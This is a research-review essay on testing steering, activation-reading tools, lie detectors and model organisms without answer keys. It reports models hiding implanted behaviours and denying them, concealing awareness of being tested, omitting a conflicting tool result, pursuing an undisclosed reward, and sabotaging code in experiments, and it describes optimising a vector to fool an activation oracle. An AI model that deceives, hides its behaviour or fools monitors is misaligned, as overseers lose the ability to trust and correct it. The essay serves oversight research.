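Honesty steering seems most promising for questions about the model's own conduct, such as whether it ran an experiment or skipped a step in a proof. The model may well have the information to answer these questions even when people can't check the answers, and the contrast scenarios are about this kind of question. However, the model had made a mistake in every one of those scenarios, so a vector that made it report mistakes regardless would have scored well. Such a vector would have done less well on AuditBench, where the investigator had to identify the particular hidden behaviour. To rule out indiscriminate reporting, a developer would also need to steer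 models that have made no mistakes and count how often they falsely report one. A false report that an experiment was faulty could lead people to discard a sound result.

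## How can one tell that an intervention worked without an answer key?

Suppose a developer uses labelled easy questions to build a steering vector meant to make a model give true answers. People wrote the labels, so the vector may instead track what people find convincing. Suppose also that the true answer and the convincing answer match on 99% of easy yes-or-no questions but only 60% of hard ones, and that 95% of the time the steered model gives the answer its vector tracks, whether that is the true one or the convincing one. The table shows how many answers would be correct on average.

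| Questions | Vector tracks truth | Vector tracks persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 190 | 188 |
| 200 hard | 190 | 118 |

The difference on the hard questions is very large, but nobody can score those questions. The developer sees only the scores on the easy questions, which typically vary by about three questions either way by chance.

Most of the easy questions provide no evidence about whether the vector tracks truth or convincingness, because the true answer is also the convincing one and the model is equally likely to give it in either case. On questions where the two differ, the model is 19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.05) to give the true but unconvincing answer when the vector tracks truth as when it tracks convincingness. A random sample of 200 easy questions contains two of these on average, and there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that it contains none.

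The developer could instead collect 20 such questions on purpose, drawing on common misconceptions or on fluent proofs with errors that a computer can find. A truth vector would get about 19 of them right and a persuasiveness vector about one. But the developer has to think of the rival property first, and the labels have to come from a source that persuasiveness can't influence. Graders who believe a flawed proof will label it correct, and the disagreement between truth and persuasiveness will disappear from the data.

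Without such questions, the developer would measure 94% accuracy in testing and get 59% in use. Users might not complain, because the wrong answers would be convincing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* gives the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where a method's failure could go undetected until it caused a catastrophe. The paper recommends testing on datasets built to contain the difficulties likely to arise in the real task.

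### Checks that need no correct answers

If a model calls both a statement and its negation true, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 30% of statement-negation pairs is therefore wrong in at least 15% of its verdicts. The same holds when it gives different answers to two paraphrases of a yes-or-no question. Consistency checks can therefore set a minimum error rate on hard questions without labels. They can't set a maximum, because a model that always repeated the expert consensus could pass every check and still share all the experts' mistakes.

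Negation would probably not reveal the persuasiveness vector, since people seldom find a claim and its opposite equally convincing. Paraphrasing a confident argument in a hesitant tone might, because it changes how convincing the argument is but not whether it is correct. A model steered towards truth should therefore give both versions the same verdict.

Another check is whether the effect grows with steering strength and reverses with the sign. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this check on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. They built a vector from 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and tried strengths from −1 to 1. In three models, steering towards the evaluator made the model mention being in a test more often. Another model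 returned nothing at some high strengths. Steering the three models the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions, because they were already very rare. An effect can therefore fail to reverse because the behaviour has little room to decrease. A smooth increase shows that the vector influences the behaviour, but a vector that only made answers more persuasive would produce one too.

Random vectors of the same length show whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Heidari and colleagues used random directions in a related way, to check whether a probe for evaluation awareness predicted which prompts would make a model mention the test. The probe's strongest correlation at any layer was only 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. Random directions reached 0.134 in the same model and did better than the probe in four of the six models. Taking the best of many layers can produce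 a positive result from noise. A developer who picks the best of 1,520 steering settings, as Herbster and colleagues did, should therefore run the same search with random vectors.

To check whether a supposed truth vector tracks truth or persuasiveness, a developer could compare it with a vector for a confident tone. If both changed the model's answers in the same way, the developer would have reason to doubt the supposed truth vector. A random vector can't help with this check, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost at right angles to the directions for both truth and persuasiveness.

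The developer could also build several vectors from different kinds of easy questions and compare the answers they produce on hard ones. If two vectors lead to different answers on 40% of yes-or-no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 40%. Agreement is reassuring only if the vectors come from sources with different errors, because two vectors built from the same graders' labels could agree by sharing the graders' mistakes.

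It is better to compare the model's answers than the vectors themselves, because two vectors can point in almost unrelated directions and both work. In *Dreaming Vectors*, an independent experiment on the model Gemma 2 9B, pairs of vectors that steered towards the same concept mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.05. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

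Tests for side effects can reveal damage, though they can't show that hard answers improved. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 82.2% to 78.9% with the mirror method and 65.8% with the target method. Some side effects can be measured without labels. For example, a constant vector for compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. If a truth vector made answers longer and more confident without changing their conclusions, the developer should suspect that it tracks persuasiveness.

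Some hard questions acquire answers later. A developer can have the steered and unsteered models forecast events, wait for the outcomes, and compare the models by their Brier scores. For one forecast, this score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the model gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The outcome can't be in the pretraining text, and no grader's opinion affects it.

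Forecasts take time to resolve, though, and a developer needs many of them. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% would require about 1,500 separate questions per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones. Questions that resolve within a few months may also differ from the ones the developer cares about. A vector that improves election forecasts might not help the model interpret an ambiguous experiment.

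### The problem of the judge

Most studies of open-ended answers use another language model as the judge. If the features that persuade people also raise that judge's scores, it will give high scores to answers steered with the persuasiveness vector. Herbster and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-oss-120B, with pairwise comparisons and the two judge-free measures described earlier.

One check compared a steered answer with an honest one using a separate model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each sentence's meaning. It matched every sentence in the steered answer to the closest one in the honest answer, then did the same in reverse. The reverse match is needed because an answer that admits only one of three mistakes may be honest in every sentence and still omit the other two. In Llama-3.3-70B, similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26, close to the judge's choice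 of layer 26.

They also calculated the cross-entropy of each steered answer,

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, honest instruction)

where yₜ is token t of the answer, T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability from the unsteered model. H is low when the unsteered model, told to be honest, could easily have written the same text. In Llama, it was lowest near the chosen strengths for the two selective methods. With a constant honesty vector it rose at higher strengths, and in Qwen3.6-27B the selectively steered answers stayed about as improbable as the dishonest ones. Cross-entropy therefore supports only some of the honesty results.

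Lastly, they had the judge compare two answers to the same prompt, shown in random order, and pick the better one. They converted the wins into chess-style ratings, which ranked the steering strengths in much the same order as the original scores. This makes it unlikely that the 0–100 scale produced the result. But GPT-oss-120B was the judge both times, so a style that biased its scores could also have biased its choices between pairs.

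A judge may also succeed for reasons that don't apply to hard cases. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, used a judge with 9 billion parameters to catch lies by models with 27 to 120 billion. Its method reached an average AUROC of 0.926 using only the text. The judge first answered the question itself, then looked for false claims in the other model's reply.

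EleutherAI tested how much a judge's ability to detect lies depended on whether it could answer the questions itself. The team chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same reply to each, saying that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie only for the first 60. Although the wording was identical, three judges separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer a question itself predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can guess which questions another model can answer from which ones it can answer itself, but it can't do this for an unsolved problem.

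### The way of scoring can change the winner

Even when the correct output is known, the result can depend on how researchers score it. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, made edits in batches of 16 to GPT-J and scored them in three ways. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and with two methods that put the new facts into the prompt. One of these includes every fact in the batch and the other retrieves the four most relevant. These are the results on CounterFact:

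| Method | Right answer more probable than the alternative | Share of answer tokens ranked first | Answer appears in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| All facts in the prompt | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| No edit | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |

Of the four methods, MEMIT did best when the right answer only had to be more probable than one alternative, the usual test for this dataset, and worst when each token of the answer had to be the model's top choice. When Pohl and colleagues searched the generated text for the answer on RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J scored higher than any edited version.

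Searching the text for the expected answer can also count an accidental match as a success. One prompt was about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked. The edited model wrote about his career and then wrongly gave Rome as his birthplace, which matched the expected answer. Pohl and colleagues rated 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common in longer texts. For hard cases, where there is no expected answer to search for, a developer should score an intervention in several ways and be suspicious if only one of them shows an improvement.

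### Reading the activations instead of the answers

If a developer could read what a model represents, they might be able to check an intervention without judging its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, training minimises

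‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The describing model gets a higher reward the closer the activation rebuilt from its description is to the original. This reward needs no labels for what an activation means, though the researchers first trained both models on text summaries to keep the descriptions readable. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An answer key would have marked this correct, although the model had not reported the tool's output. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traced its computation supported this.

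Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to steer. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, so the description apparently captured something that affected its choice.

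The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Broad themes and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Nobody can check a description of the model's beliefs in the same way.

Activation oracles are models that answer a developer's questions about an activation, such as whether the model thinks the user is a man. They are convenient, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also made up explanations and stated them confidently, and a leading question makes these inventions harder to recognise.

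*Dreaming Vectors* shows how such a check can fail when a vector is optimised to pass it. The experimenter first optimised a vector to make an oracle answer that Gemma 2 was thinking about birds. With this vector added, Gemma named five birds when asked for any five animals. The experimenter then searched for a vector that would get the same answer from the oracle but change Gemma's final activations as little as possible. With the second vector, Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion, and it still named no birds when the vector was made more than three times as strong.

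This project took about 20 hours, and the deception worked reliably only for the concept of birds. The experimenter was also trying to fool the oracle, which most developers would not be doing. Still, a developer who tries hundreds of steering settings and keeps the one with the best oracle score is also optimising against the oracle, though less directly. It would be safer to choose the settings with one check and test the final choice with another.

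A probe is an especially poor check on a steering vector that points in the same direction. In the worked example for honesty, steering moved an activation's projection from 1 to 6, which a probe along that direction would classify as honest. That result follows from adding the vector, whatever the model then writes.

### Lie detectors as checkers

A lie detector could in principle measure whether steering had made a model more honest on questions nobody can answer. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings where models contradicted facts they knew, hid their abilities or gave false reasons for an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to the 0.95 mentioned earlier on the kinds of lie used in training. On new kinds, the AUROC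 was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without this training.

More training did not close the gap. Detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. For example, one trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

A detector that is worse at catching unfamiliar lies could make steering look successful when it had only changed how the model lies. Suppose a model lies in half of its answers, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar lies and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. If its scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of honest answers, the detector catches about 85% of familiar lies and about 37% of unfamiliar ones. If all the lies were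 familiar and steering replaced them with unfamiliar ones, the share of answers flagged would fall from 47.5% to 23.5%, although the model lied as often as before.

The labels are also uncertain. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. A model that switches its answer after a user disagrees may be lying, or it may have been unsure. These two cases would be harder to tell apart on hard questions, where models are more often unsure.

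Probes had these problems too. EleutherAI tested five on varied deception datasets, and each gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one dataset. A developer who used such a probe to choose between interventions on that dataset would have preferred the one that produced more lies.

In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, the much larger Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning. Stronger models may therefore be better checkers, but many of these lies concerned facts the model had already learned.

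### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better because it recognises a test, which can look just like a successful intervention. A steering vector could even cause this if the honest examples used to build it look more like a safety test than the dishonest ones, because the vector may then partly represent being in a test. The steered model would be honest in evaluations for a reason that might not hold in real use.

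Models represent the difference between test prompts and real conversations. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a layer where a probe separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes in Llama-3.3-70B correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. Herbster and colleagues got most of their honesty results in this model, but they leave evaluation awareness for future work.

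A fall in how often models mention being tested is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of evaluations in which the model said unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. From the transcripts alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware.

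Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested by describing activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. They also steered Opus 4.6 with the difference in activations between a prompt announcing a test and a matched control. Steering towards awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic also tended to lower it.

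These comparisons support the method for groups of transcripts, but a developer may need to know about a single answer. To test other tools on single answers, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a "§" sign to its response when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They tried ten probes, activation oracles, and a technique that translates activations into likely words. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions.

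Steering against evaluation awareness could still help check another intervention. In a hypothetical example, honesty steering raises the share of honest answers from 50% to 80%. The developer repeats the test while also steering the model away from recognising evaluations. If honesty steering then raises the share from 45% to 75%, recognition of the test probably doesn't explain the gain. If the share rises only from 45% to 50%, most of the original gain probably depended on the model recognising the test. However, the second vector may have side effects. If it overlaps with the honesty direction, it could cancel part of the honesty steering and make a real improvement look like a response to the test.

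## Do tests on models with known hidden behaviour carry over to other models?

All these checks leave some doubt because nobody knows the correct answer. Researchers can know it if they create the fault themselves. They train a model to behave in some unwanted way and to deny it, then apply an intervention such as honesty steering and see whether it exposes the behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The researchers who trained it can score the result, while the person or program investigating it works without labels. The test is useful for hard cases only if an intervention that exposes an implanted fault would also expose one that nobody implanted.

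### Searching for an implanted behaviour

AuditBench contains 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, one makes up citations about AI safety, and another gives only praise to people who seem to work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama-3.3-70B in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either only by having them imitate evasive replies or by also penalising confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

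The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that chats with a model without knowing what behaviour was implanted in it. With the steering tool, each message gets two replies, an ordinary one and one generated with an honesty vector added at layer 40. The agent can compare the two and follow up on anything odd. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and another model decides whether any of them describes the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each model and tool.

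A tool succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. This is fair for comparing tools, since each gets the same number of guesses, but a developer facing an unknown fault would have ten guesses and no way to tell which was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and only 22.3% with honesty steering. Steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. The best tool raised success to 58.0% without using activations, by having another model write many text openings for the target model to continue. The honesty vector came from a single contrast pair, and Herbster and colleagues' vector did far better on AuditBench models.

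Success also depended on how the models were trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stricter kind. In the harder second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easier group could be much too confident in it.

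AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an investigator would find a fault in a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models as a control. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

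### Does the model know that it is lying?

A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. The model is lying only in the first case, which is also the only one where honesty steering could bring out a contrary belief. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argued that these cases are hard to tell apart.

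In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs contrary to what they said. For three families, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only the behaviour. For three others, the models might have learned only which outputs go with which inputs. The best evidence came from models trained to treat the user as a man or as a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. Even among these, one model trained to assume the user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new tasks.

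Cooney and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, without any special training, falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four AuditBench behaviours, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. This casts doubt on how Sheshadri and colleagues interpreted their own models' confessions. They took confessions made before the models were trained not to confess as a sign that the models knew about their behaviours.

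Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. The organisms' written reasoning includes the hidden fact and a decision to deny it. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of belief in that fact. This check may not show that a model holds the belief, because the training examples included the reasoning and the model could be reciting it.

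They also tested six of the organisms on tasks where the hidden belief is relevant but the user doesn't ask about it. For example, a user might ask for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Models with a hidden belief about gender used it in 60% of new tasks when built on the older Qwen model and 78% when built on the newer one. Two others, trained to make deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. These rates did not have to reach 100%, because a model can often answer such questions acceptably without using the belief.

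Cooney and colleagues then tried lie detectors on these organisms and on models prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the medians for three detectors, with AUROC for comparison.

| What the detector reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
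|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would count as lies. A detector that catches 5% of lies and correctly passes 99% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52, even if it ranks lies above honest answers fairly well. With an AUROC of 0.75, and scores for lies and honest answers that follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 0.68. But finding that threshold requires labelled lies from the same kind of model, which a developer wouldn't have.

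When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, the detectors in the first and last rows already scored close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whatever causes it. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline.

A fourth detector, a model that read the organisms' reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured this detector because it included only lies that had left a sign in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can't prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says unless they already have some way of detecting the lie. A testbed with verified beliefs therefore leaves out the lies that no method can yet detect.

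### Traces of narrow training

Implanting a behaviour can also make it unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of random web text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed the average change in the middle layer's activation:

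δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. Researchers had trained one model on false facts about baking. When Minder and colleagues steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about baking cakes. An agent given such clues identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 organisms after sending the models at most five messages. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 messages.

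Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing cakes regardless of the input. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

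Ordinary training uses data on a huge range of subjects, so a fault that arises from it is much less likely to shift every activation in one direction. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad chat training. A method that reads activations could therefore do very well on model organisms and find nothing in a deployed model. This doesn't directly explain the success of Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector, which they didn't build from such shifts. Still, any kind of steering may bring out a behaviour more easily when narrow training has imprinted it so strongly.

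Mixing unrelated text into the training data seemed to help. When there was as much unrelated text as original training text, the agents' average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject, though some models also learned the false facts less well. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that this did not work reliably. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four.

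How a model had acquired a quirk still greatly affected how easy the quirk was to find. The most realistic method added examples of the quirk to the model's original post-training data. Quirks trained this way were usually among the hardest to find with either steering or oracles. Quirks that a model had learned by imitating another organism were also hard to find. Oracles identified 16.3% of them, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. The models had only about a billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to larger models.

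Narrow training can also make a method look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Training on one-word answers had left one of them unable to explain its decisions, so asking it for reasons revealed nothing. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. A tool that translates activations into likely words improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

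To limit such damage, they recommend moving an organism's weights partway back to the original, which means scaling a task vector by a number q between 0 and 1. In a model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, medical accuracy recovered as q fell, and reducing q to 0.8 did not change how often the bias appeared.

Wang and colleagues also had an agent audit 163 models with biases about patients' race, gender or age. Honesty steering helped it find the racial bias but lowered its average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. A result for one hidden behaviour may not hold for another, even when the same team trains and audits the models.

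### What would make a test informative about hard cases?

A better testbed would use models whose outputs verifiably differ from what they internally represent as true, and whose faults nobody created on purpose. The people choosing the intervention would be unable to judge the outputs, and would have to choose their method, including the layer and strength, before seeing the answers.

Blind tests come closest to this last condition. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing that it had learned in training to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and three of them found out. The organisers of the lie-detection contest that EleutherAI entered kept their final test data secret. This was sensible, because teams could submit a new detector every half hour and adjust it to the public leaderboard.

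The table compares these tests with others, including the censored Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues studied.

| Testbed | Verified beliefs | Natural faults | Too hard for the testers to judge | Method fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cooney and colleagues' organisms | Yes, mainly from written reasoning | No | No | Mostly |
| Anthropic's blind audit | Fairly strong evidence | No | No | Teams worked blind |
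| Lie-detection contest | For simple facts | No | No | Yes, for the final test |
| Censored Qwen models | Partly | Closest | No | Mostly |

AuditBench gets "partly" in the last column because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the steering strength on 12 of the 56 models, using a classifier that was given the hidden behaviours. The censored models come closest to having natural faults because their developers, not the people testing them, caused the false answers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in experimental scenarios. Such cases could also serve as tests.

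With natural faults, however, researchers can count the ones a method finds but not the ones it misses, because nobody has a complete list. Comparing a faulty model with a different, sound one is also risky, because a detector may learn to recognise which model is writing instead of detecting the fault. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports this problem in detectors for models that deliberately underperform. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when the comparison stayed within one model.

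The main weakness of these testbeds here is that almost anyone can recognise the behaviour, such as flattery or a false claim about a capital city, once someone names it. A harder test could use a model trained to conceal errors in mathematical proofs. Developers who can't follow the proofs would choose a steering vector and its strength, and an automated proof checker would then show which errors the steered model had admitted. The fault would still be artificial, but the test could reveal whether the developers had chosen a vector that only made the model sound more candid.

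## Can training without correct labels do the job instead?

Steering and editing are worth the trouble on hard cases only if ordinary training doesn't work just as well. Even without correct labels for those cases, developers can fine-tune a model on easier questions that people can answer, on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, or on labels the model produces itself.

### Training on easy questions

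In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested how well labels for easy questions carry over to hard ones, using questions that ranged from third-grade science to university physics. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were based on difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and answer. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. Different measures often classed different questions as hard, so the results didn't depend on a single definition of difficulty.

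They then tested Llama-2-70B on hard questions after either putting about ten other questions with correct answers in its prompt or training it on 160 such questions. These examples were either easy or hard. Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the performance gap between a model with no supervision and one given correct labels for hard questions. When the test questions were at university level, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Fine-tuning on short mathematics problems carried over less well to long ones.

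Training on easy questions can be the better choice if the labels for hard questions contain more mistakes. In one comparison by Hase and colleagues, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard questions with 20% wrong. But they caution that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

Later work found narrower limits. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how more than 4,000 models had done on each question. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

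P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. Researchers divided each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The gains were largest for groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difficulty gap grew. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes made a model worse.

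Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to a difference between which questions are hard for people and which are hard for models. Human measures of difficulty barely correlated with their model-based measures, so the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may have included many that are easy for models. But developers lack correct labels where questions are hard for people, so the human measures are closer to the developer's problem. Together, the two studies suggest that labels for easy questions help most when a question is hard for people but not for the model. On questions that are hard for both, there may be little to elicit. The starting models also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already been through instruction training, which may have elicited much of what labels for easy questions could add.

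Two other results suggest that the choice of easy examples matters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied training in which a teacher model gives feedback on a student model's own attempts. Students that practised only on grade-school problems, or only on very hard ones, generally did worse than those that practised on a mixture. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a small model to find violations of simple coding rules, then tested it on rules that are harder to check. The training carried over when each prompt described the rule, but the score on the hard rules was 0% when the training prompts only asked for "code quality issues". Part of that zero is probably because the scoring required the model to identify the right kind of violation. Still, a developer who can clearly describe the wanted property seems to need fewer labels.

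### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may be able to label hard questions, but with many mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) imitated this situation by using a small model as the supervisor in place of a human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They then compared the supervisor's score with the score the large model reached when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the student recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap.

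On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. The stronger models almost always did better than their supervisors, but the share of the gap they recovered varied. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they recovered only about 10%.

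A student trained to match its supervisor's labels can also learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues countered this by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helps only if the student's predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's labels.

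Stopping the training at the best moment recovered another 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the student's error depends on the quality of the weak supervisor and that too much training on weak labels increases this error.

Large models may be more likely to copy mistakes from human supervisors than from these small models. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of practice at predicting what people believe, including when they are wrong. The large models had no special practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and the largest ones copied them least.

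Recent progress on small models has been fast. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and found a method that recovered 97%.

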